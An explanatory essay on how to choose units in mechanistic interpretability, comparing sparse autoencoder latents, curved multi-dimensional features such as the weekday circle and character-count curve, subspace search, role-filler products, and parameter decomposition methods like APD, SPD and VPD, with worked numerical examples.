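Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how wide an SAE should be, because an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct them perfectly with only one active latent per token, by giving each possible activation vector its own latent.

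In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found a trade-off in choosing k, the number of active latents. Simple token patterns described latents better when k was lower. When k was higher, latents tracked known properties such as sentiment more closely, and removing one affected fewer of the model's possible outputs. The advantages of higher k disappeared at k = 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, where many latents fire on a large share of tokens.

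The training text limits which features the SAE can learn. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the data that Bricken and colleagues used, but that is still about 10 million of the 8 billion tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would occur only eight times. The text need not contain every form of a concept, since latents trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations for text alone also responded to relevant images. Passage length also matters, because a latent can't learn to respond to anything before the start of the passage. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages, which they suspect are too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

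## The case for subspaces and curved shapes

A latent has only a strength, but some properties don't fit on a scale from absent to strong. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle. Some researchers therefore argue that the right unit is sometimes a subspace (a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent) together with the shape that the activations trace inside it. They call a smooth shape of this kind, such as a circle or a curve, a manifold. On this view, a dictionary of single directions splits one such unit into many pieces, each of which looks like a separate feature.

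### When two dimensions belong together

Any two unrelated features span a plane, so finding a plane doesn't show that a model has a two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of a feature that needs more than one dimension. Under this definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never present together. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent. Breeds of dog are never present together, so each breed could have its own direction. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

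Days arranged around a circle are hard to split. The horizontal and vertical coordinates are not independent, because the vertical one must be zero when the horizontal one is at its maximum, and rotating the axes doesn't help. If seven equally common breeds each have their own direction, the coordinate along any one of those directions is zero for the other six breeds, or 86% of cases. But a straight line passes through at most two of seven points on a circle, so the coordinate along any direction has the same value for at most 29% of days. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to splitting in either way, and the result is a matter of degree.

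Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional features without specifying any in advance. They grouped the latents of SAEs by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In three of the 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined score of irreducibility. They found few other multi-dimensional groups that they could interpret, and they weren't sure whether their method had missed some or few exist.

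The definition concerns only the statistics of activations, so they also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. They moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. When they also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mostly on the point's angle.

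The plane found by grouping latents worked too. At layer 8 of Mistral, it was slightly less effective than a circle fitted directly to the activations, but it also worked at layer 6, where the fitted circle had almost no effect. An SAE can therefore be good for finding shapes even if its individual latents are the wrong units.

### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a more elaborate shape, found in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a task that involves continuous counting. To predict where each line ends in text with a fixed line width, a model must track the number of characters so far, work out the width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks at every width with high probability by the third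 line.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (a score of 1 would be perfect), so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction.

A curve has an advantage over a line because later parts of the network read activations with dot products. Along a line, the dot product with any fixed direction only rises or only falls as the count increases, so it can't single out counts near 45. Along a curve, the dot product with some direction can peak at 45. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would also work, but would require far more dimensions.

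Ten latents in the researchers' dictionary cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one fires at counts between about 35 and 55, and another between 45 and 65. Usually two are active at a time, and together the ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks. The latents and the curve are therefore two descriptions of the same thing, which Gurnee and colleagues call a duality.

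Some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when a certain number of characters remain. Heads that line up the curves at different numbers of remaining characters together estimate how much room is left. Removing the subspace in an early layer raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count of 42 characters at the end of one line changed the model's line-breaking, even when the researchers altered only the six dimensions that contain the curve.

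It is less clear whether a model needs exactly this curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) trained models to arrange their character counts in particular ways. Models trained to place the counts on an idealised helix made line-breaking errors of 7.3 characters on average, compared with 8.4 for an evenly spaced line. Ordinary training on the task did much better than either, with errors of 4.6 characters. Over the full range of counts, that training left the activations about as far from the helix as before (R² of 0.19, compared with 0.18 beforehand).

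### How a dictionary covers a circle

Suppose a network represents compass headings on a circle of radius 1, and someone trains an SAE on it. Latent activations can't be negative, so two latents can't cover the circle. Four latents pointing north, east, south and west can, but a northeast heading then needs two of them at strength 0.71. Adding a northeast latent lets the SAE use one latent at strength 1, which is sparser and has a lower L1 penalty. The table shows the headings halfway between two latents, which are the hardest to represent.

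| Latents, evenly spaced | Angle to the nearest latent | Smallest squared error with one latent | Total activation when two latents rebuild the heading exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 36 | 5° | 0.008 | 1.004 |

Adding latents improves both columns on the right, so a wide dictionary tends to divide the circle into many narrow latents. This is one source of feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace a general latent in a smaller one.

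The 36 latents preserve nearly all the information about the heading, but a list of them doesn't record which are neighbours or that the headings form a loop. A right turn of 90 degrees is a single rotation of the plane, but describing it with latents takes 36 separate connections, each from one latent to the one nine places further round. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax".

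Steering with one latent can also go wrong. If the activation points north, adding a large amount of the east latent produces a vector that is too long and points between north and east. Turning the heading east also requires removing the north component.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a curved shape. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the shape, as the four compass latents do. In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the shape. In dilution, which lies between the two, many overlapping latents are active at each point and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

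They first used artificial data made by adding together a few shapes at a time from a set of 48, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAE captured the shapes best when it could use about four latents per input. With fewer latents the shapes shattered, and with more they became diluted.

They then trained five types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. To reconstruct a shape well, these SAEs needed far more latents than the shape had dimensions, so they were in the diluted state. Many latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. An accurate automatic label for one of these latents could still give no hint of a timeline. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* similarly reports that automatic labels for position latents in open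 models often miss the latents' role in counting.

### Moving along the curve

If a shape is the right unit, following it should change the model's behaviour more naturally than cutting across it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each correct answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model gives each answer. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line.

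The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the circle's centre, so the activation there hardly favours any day. Along the curve, the model's answers moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, while along the straight line the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The next table gives the average distance between the model's answers and the curve of its normal answers, where lower is better.

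| Concept | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Both routes end at the same activation, so the advantage is in the intermediate steps. It matters more for a partial change, such as making a character slightly older, than for replacing Monday with Thursday.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the model's answers follow their natural curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match for ages was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for the straight line. In a network trained to predict video of a car in a valley, following the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while following the straight line produced blurred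 images and then a jump.

The weekday circle may be a poor example of a continuous shape, however. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered the model by changing the activation at layer 28 of 32. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the steering in the same model at layer 2, and the model's behaviour changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. One would expect this pattern from seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

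They also looked for anything that might lie between the days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards the previous and the next one. The shifts are real, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the day about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

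When a prompt expressed uncertainty, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre along one day's spoke, rather than around the ring into the gaps between days. This is close to what we would expect from sparse linear features, with one direction per day and a strength that reflects confidence. But Gupta and colleagues point out that days are already discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Their result is therefore only weak evidence about character counts, which take every value from 1 to 150 in text.

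### Searching for the subspace that carries a variable

Researchers can also start from a variable they expect the model to compute and search for the subspace that carries it. Distributed alignment search does this with pairs of prompts. It takes the activation h_o from an original prompt and h_c from another prompt, and computes

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o),

where the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The formula replaces the part of h_o inside the subspace with the matching part of h_c and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts R, with the model's weights fixed, until the swap changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts.

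The earlier two-neuron layer shows how this works. Let R be the single direction for French, (0.8, 0.6). The English contract had activations (−3, 4) and a French reading of 0, while the French novel had a French reading of 5. The swap gives (−3, 4) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1, 7), which is the vector for the French contract.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August". It found subspaces of up to eight dimensions for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the MLP at layer 18, swapping either input changed the model's answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the answer worked almost perfectly. So this MLP seems to combine the two inputs.

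To work out what month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 instead of rotating along the month circle. It later converts the sum, 14, to February. At the token where the calculation takes place, Feucht and colleagues couldn't find a circle for the answer month until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the activity for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually output 14 (or sometimes 114). They had trained the subspaces separately for each task, so the search had not optimised for this swap.

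The sum lies on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A number's place on the circle of period 10 gives its last digit. About 0.2% of the layer's neurons, 28 in total, do much of the adding, in clusters that each handle one period. This partly conflicts with Engels and colleagues' claim that the calendar circles are the fundamental unit of computation in such tasks. The model can read the starting month from its circle, as their experiments suggest, and then do the addition elsewhere. The best available account of this calculation involves subspaces, circles and neurons.

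### Roles and fillers

Adding up features also loses word order. If a sentence is represented by the sum of its words' directions, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. Keeping track of which word goes with which position is known in cognitive science as the binding problem. One solution is the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It gives each word (the filler) and each position (the role) a vector, and multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in its position's vector.

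For example, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" be (3, 1), the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). Multiplying "cats" by the subject role gives a grid with (1, 2) in its first column and zeros in its second. Multiplying "dogs" by the object role gives a grid with zeros in its first column and (3, 1) in its second. The sum of the two grids represents the sentence. Swapping the animals swaps the columns, whereas a plain sum of the two words would be (4, 3) in either order.

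In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), tested whether networks arrive at such products without anyone designing them in. They fitted a model of the form

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

to a network's internal vectors, where fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role and ⊗ is the multiplication described above. W and b allow the grid to be stretched, rotated and shifted into the network's own coordinates. They then gave the rest of the network the vector from this formula instead of its own, and checked whether it still produced the same output.

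The output changed little, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven large language models. They studied GPT-OSS-20b in the most detail, testing it on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They could also edit the structure. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were clever.

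A dictionary of directions could represent the same sentences with one latent for each pair, such as "cats as subject". But with 20,000 words and 10 roles this needs 200,000 latents, whereas the products need only the shared map W and 20,010 vectors. McCoy and colleagues also fitted their formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. There would be no reason to expect this if each pair had its own latent. But the researchers chose the fillers and roles themselves and tested them on tasks with an obvious symbolic structure, so the result doesn't show how to find the right roles in free-flowing text.

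### What would settle it

A defender of sparse linear features can accept most of these findings. Engels and colleagues say that their circles are linear in one sense, since each lies in a plane and adds to the rest of the activation vector. Products of roles and fillers are also added together. An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their shape, even if it spreads that shape over many latents. The remaining disagreement is about which description is shorter and easier to use.

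Linear features are also easier to find without knowing what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking with probes alone and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They found the right quantities with the help of the latents. They warn that describing a shape directly takes a lot of researchers' time and is difficult when nobody knows how to parametrise the concept.

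Researchers have made some progress on finding shapes without labels. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they fire together or exclude one another, after accounting for how often each fires. This recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did, failed in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, which covered only three shapes. Bhalla and colleagues call their own method a workaround, because some latents respond to several shapes and blur the groups. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a method intended to steer along curved paths without labels.

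Showing that a curve is a real unit requires natural inputs that fall between the known points, and evidence that these in-between positions have intermediate effects on the model. Gupta and colleagues applied this standard to the weekday circle. Evidence that later layers operate on the whole shape would also help, as attention heads do when they rotate the counting curve.

Evidence for separate latents would be activations that cluster around a few directions with little in between, later neurons that respond to each latent separately, and changes to one latent that have the predicted effect without disturbing its neighbours. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking it against the levels above and below. For a latent that fires on counts from 35 to 55, testing this hypothesis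 would mean checking whether the model's line breaks depend on that latent alone or on its place among the other nine.

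## The case for decomposing the weights

A layer's activations depend on the input text as well as on the network. An SAE trained on contracts would find different latents from one trained on recipes, even in the same layer with the same weights. Some researchers therefore argue that the units should be parts of the weights, where training stores what the network has learned to do. Goodfire, where several of them work, says that reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them.

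The layer that turns a compass heading right by 90 degrees needs only four weights, which map (x, y) to (y, −x). Describing that turn with 36 latents took 36 separate connections, and 360 latents would need 360. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a transcoder can keep adding narrower latents to describe a simple step. They propose units that must add up to the network's own weights, which rules this out.

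### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers. It splits this list into components, which are lists of the same length that add up, number by number, to the original. Countless sets of components would do this, so the method adds two requirements. The network should need as few components as possible on any one input, and each component should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions within each layer.

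The requirements conflict. Treating the whole network as one component reproduces the original weights and means each input needs only one component, but that component isn't simple. Making every weight its own component gives the simplest possible parts, but each input then needs a vast number of them.

Braun and colleagues contend that a single component can hold a fact, such as that the sky is blue, even if many neurons in several layers help to store it. Shrinking that component should change the network's output on texts that require the fact and leave its output on all other texts unchanged.

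Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate how much each component of the weights matters to the output on a given input. It then adds up only the k components that matter most, runs the network with the resulting weights, and adjusts the components to bring its output closer to the original network's. Throughout training, one penalty grows with the gap between the sum of all the components and the real weights, and another grows when active components use more layers or directions than necessary.

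### The pentagon again

The toy network that stores five features in two dimensions has this weight matrix, if we ignore the slight lengthening of its directions:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Dimension 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

The natural components are five matrices of the same shape as the weight matrix, each keeping one of its columns and setting the rest to zero. Suppose only feature 2 is active, at strength 1. The full network's raw readings are 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, which the bias of −0.31 and the ReLU turn into 0, 0.69, 0, 0 and 0. With component 2 alone, the raw readings are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the final output is the same, so the network needs only one of the five components on this input.

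An SAE trained on the layer's activations could also find five units, one for each direction. But component 2 specifies both the direction (0.31, 0.95) and which input makes the network write along it. Because the toy network uses the same matrix to write and to read, component 2 also specifies which output the network gets by reading along that direction.

The two descriptions differ when features 1 and 3 are active together. The activations are then the same as if feature 2 alone were active at a lower strength, so their sparsest description uses only latent 2. But the output depends on three components of the weights. Components 1 and 3 write to the layer, and component 2 reads the result and produces the false signal for feature 2. Removing any of these three changes the output, while removing component 4 or 5 doesn't.

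APD nearly recovered the five natural components. The directions of its components matched the network's almost perfectly (an average cosine of 0.998), but the components were about 11% too short, a shrinkage like that of early SAEs. Training was brittle in this tiny network and needed an adjustment that didn't help elsewhere. In a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the directions matched similarly well and the components shrank less. Standard ways of factoring a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, can't recover all five components, because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two parts.

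In a second test, a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x) for a different input. APD found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of a second function. When Braun and colleagues split the 50 neurons between two layers, APD gave similar but less clean results, so a component can represent a computation that spans layers.

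### Testing what the network can do without

APD takes a lot of memory and compute because every component is as large as the network. For a network with 28 million weights, a thousand components would take 28 billion numbers. APD also needs the right value of k, which nobody knows for a real model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dealt with both problems.

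The SPD method splits each weight matrix into subcomponents that each read from one direction and write to one direction. A 768 by 3,072 matrix contains about 2.4 million weights, but each subcomponent can be described with only 3,840 numbers. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. A researcher can later group subcomponents that work together into full components.

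A small trained network gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can end up at any strength. Training rewards outputs that stay the same despite this, and a penalty on g pushes the importances towards zero.

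In the pentagon with feature 2 active, component 2 has an importance of 1 and the others have an importance of 0. If component 1 ends up at a strength of 0.4, its reading falls from 0.31 to 0.12, and the bias and ReLU still set it to zero. The same holds for any combination of strengths.

Switching off all the unimportant components at once would be a much weaker test. If one component adds 3 to a number and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, even though removing either one alone does. A method could also produce a separate component for every training text that reproduces the right output for that text, plus one last component that makes them all sum to the network's weights. This would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works, and it would pass if only the chosen component were left on but fail if the others were partly on too.

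SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models used for APD and in two harder ones, without the shrinkage.

### A small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and decomposed about 28 million of them. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's random test and adds a harsher one. A second optimiser adjusts the strengths of the unimportant subcomponents to damage the output as much as possible, and training then tries to repair the damage.

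VPD also penalizes subcomponents that matter on many tokens, because some had been doing two unrelated jobs. The penalty is 50 × log₂(51), or about 284, for a subcomponent that matters on 50 tokens out of 100, but it totals 235 for two that each matter on 25. It therefore favors splitting unrelated jobs between subcomponents.

The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The table shows how well the model predicts text when its weights are rebuilt from the subcomponents. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that would have been enough to train a model with the same loss.

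| Subcomponents used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (original weights) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The loss in the last row is higher than in the row above, so the supposedly unimportant subcomponents still contribute something to the model's performance. The adversarial results are worse. After 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths, the model's output diverged from the original's by 0.83 (0 would mean identical predictions), and after 320 steps it diverged by 40. Some combination of "unimportant" subcomponents can therefore ruin the model's predictions.

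It isn't obvious how robust a good decomposition should be to an adversary that chooses which inactive circuits to remove. If 100 inactive circuits each add noise of size 0.05, 50 of them positive and 50 negative, the noise cancels. An adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of 2.5, though no single circuit was doing anything important. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the changes that a researcher might realistically make, but they also think their decomposition should be more robust than it is.

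VPD needed fewer units for a given loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, but it had the advantage of training on the model's final output. When transcoders were also trained on that output, the best of them outperformed VPD under the conditions they had trained for. One kind, trained to read the original model's residual stream, did well on that stream, but its loss rose by about 3 when it read a stream containing the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD's loss rose by only 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions tested. This is good evidence that those transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of imitating each MLP.

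VPD can also decompose attention, which the case for neurons does not cover. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights together direct attention to recent tokens across several attention heads. A researcher who studied one head at a time would see only part of this mechanism. Because the units are made of weights, researchers can edit the model by editing them. Bushnaq and colleagues changed which emoticons the model predicts by altering the direction that one subcomponent writes.

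### Training a network with most of its weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the weights sparse during training instead of decomposing a finished network. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, so the network's own neurons and channels become candidates for units.

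"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" tested models trained with most of their weights set to zero on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, and for each task deleted every part the model didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

The quotation mark circuit has just nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

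Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Two brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the circuit should underestimate the nesting in long lists. The model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs strongly supports the explanation.

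Gao and colleagues found that, with the total number of weights fixed, making more of them zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, as measured by the loss on ordinary code. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave both smaller circuits and better predictions, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call these sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and don't expect them to match the best models.

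The approach also requires training a new network, while researchers usually want to understand one that already exists. Gao and colleagues have begun to train sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations, but the results are preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

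### Scale, tuning and uniqueness

The announcement of VPD, which LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) published as a narration, described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". That is optimistic, because the largest model decomposed so far has 67 million parameters, while many open models have billions. The method also uses a transformer to predict the importances, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

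The method also needs tuning. If the penalty on importance is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. This penalty and two learning rates usually need the most adjustment for each new model. The number of subcomponents matters less. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied it over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the figure above), whereas transcoders used more latents when given more.

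Decomposing the weights also does not remove the influence of the data. The components must add up to the weights, but which of the possible sets of components is chosen depends on which parts the network needs on the training text. If two mechanisms always work together in that text, the method has no basis for separating them, even if other text would provide one.

It is also unclear whether the components are any more unique than latents. The matrix that rotates a compass heading can be split into parts that read the north–south and east–west coordinates, or equally well into parts that read the two diagonals. Each pair adds up to the matrix, and if headings are spread evenly around the circle, almost every heading needs both parts, whichever pair is used. The natural unit is the whole rotation, which the method can find only by grouping subcomponents afterwards. That grouping has its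 own setting, which Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune carefully.

The steady number of subcomponents in use doesn't show that different runs find the same ones either, because two runs could each find a different set of 7,000. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% of latents for one type of transcoder. This shows that VPD doesn't split its units as transcoders do. But this measure also counts a subcomponent with no match in VPD's favour, so it can't show that the two runs found the same parts.

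## The case that no single set of units is correct

Some researchers suspect that a network has no single correct set of units. One argument is that the evidence fits several sets equally well, so it can't show that any one of them is right. For example, the matrix that rotates a compass heading splits equally well into two different pairs of parts, and these researchers suspect that such cases are common. Another argument is that the right unit depends on what a researcher wants to know or do.

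The two arguments lead to different conclusions. If the evidence fits two sets of units, one of them may still be correct, even if nobody can find out which. But if the right unit depends on the question, people who ask different questions can choose different units without disagreeing.

### Room for one more latent

Sparsity was the reason to prefer the axes "French" and "legal" in the layer with two neurons, but it doesn't always favour the set a person would choose. The French contract had activations (1, 7), and someone could add a third latent, "French contract", in the same direction, (0.14, 0.99). The contract would then need one active latent instead of two.

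| Text | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| English novel | none | none |
| French novel | French 5 | French 5 |
| English contract | legal 5 | legal 5 |
| French contract | French 5, legal 5 | French contract 7.1 |
| Average number active | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average total activation | 5 | 4.3 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly. The larger one is sparser on either measure, so training favors a third latent if the SAE has room for one. Whether the layer seems to have two units or three then depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

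Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat the choice of units as a problem of identifiability, a term from statistics. Evidence identifies a quantity if only one value fits the evidence. Otherwise, it leaves a set of descriptions that fit equally well, which they call an equivalence class. Reconstruction error alone identifies very little, because blends such as "French plus legal" and "French minus legal" rebuild the activations just as well as separate "French" and "legal" features. Sparsity rules out many such blends, but several sparse dictionaries can still reach similar losses.

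*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data where the researchers knew the true features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

More varied evidence makes the equivalence class smaller. If every cheerful text in the data is about sport and every gloomy one is about politics, no method can separate mood from topic, but a few gloomy match reports would help. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two dictionaries that fit the same activations may predict different results for an experiment nobody has run yet.

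### What the evidence allows researchers to claim

Joshi and colleagues also ask what each kind of evidence lets a researcher claim about a unit. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question, with refusal as an example.

On the lowest rung of the causal ladder, a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, which shows that the layer contains information about refusal. On the middle rung, a researcher changes the activations and the model refuses more often. This shows that the change affects refusal on the prompts tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, because another route through the network might produce the same behaviour. The highest rung concerns a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular harmful request if one activation had been different.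 Answering that requires assumptions about what else stays fixed.

Joshi and colleagues applied the ladder to 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. The exact share depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the result is better evidence of loose wording than of mistaken findings. The wording still matters for units, because "this latent fires on French text" describes a correlation, while "this latent is the model's concept of French" also implies that the model uses the latent and that no other unit would do as well.

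### Large units or many units

Much of the argument that the right choice of units depends on the question comes from the survey by Mueller and colleagues. They call a unit a mediator if an input affects the output through it. To measure a unit's importance, a researcher runs the model normally and again with the unit set to another value, then compares the outputs. Smaller units give more precise explanations, but there are far more of them to test. The table shows this for GPT-2 small.

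| Unit | Number in the model | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | Quick to test | Doesn't show how the layer holds information |
| Attention head | 144 | Shows how information moves between tokens | Nearly always has several roles |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | Researchers can still test every one | May respond to unrelated things |
| Group of neurons in one MLP | 2 to the power 3,072 | Can capture a pattern across neurons | Far too many to test |
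| Direction | Infinite | Can match a single concept | Takes an extra tool to find |

Mueller and colleagues match the unit to the goal. Someone who only wants to locate a behaviour can test layers or neurons one by one. Someone who already has a hypothesis about the steps of a computation can search for the subspace that carries each variable. Mueller and colleagues consider SAEs a strong starting point for explaining a behaviour without a hypothesis, although the latents may not be faithful to the model and take a lot of work to label.

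Searching without a hypothesis matters because people can guess wrong about what a network represents. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and expected it to record which squares held black pieces and which held white ones. Later work found that it records which pieces belong to the player whose turn it is and which belong to the opponent, so each piece's label switches every turn.

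Joshi and colleagues make the trade-off more exact by asking how precisely a researcher must identify the units for each task. Classifying texts requires very little precision, because a linear boundary can still separate French texts from the rest after any reversible linear mixing of the activations. Steering a model may require only finding the subspace that holds the concept, not the specific directions inside it. Editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual units.

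### DeepMind's change of course

In 2025 part of the field began to judge units by their results on practical tasks. Nanda and colleagues proposed pragmatic interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should pick a test task on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge methods by their results on it. On this view, better reconstruction error, sparsity or label scores don't count as progress in themselves. Barez and colleagues list this approach separately from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms.

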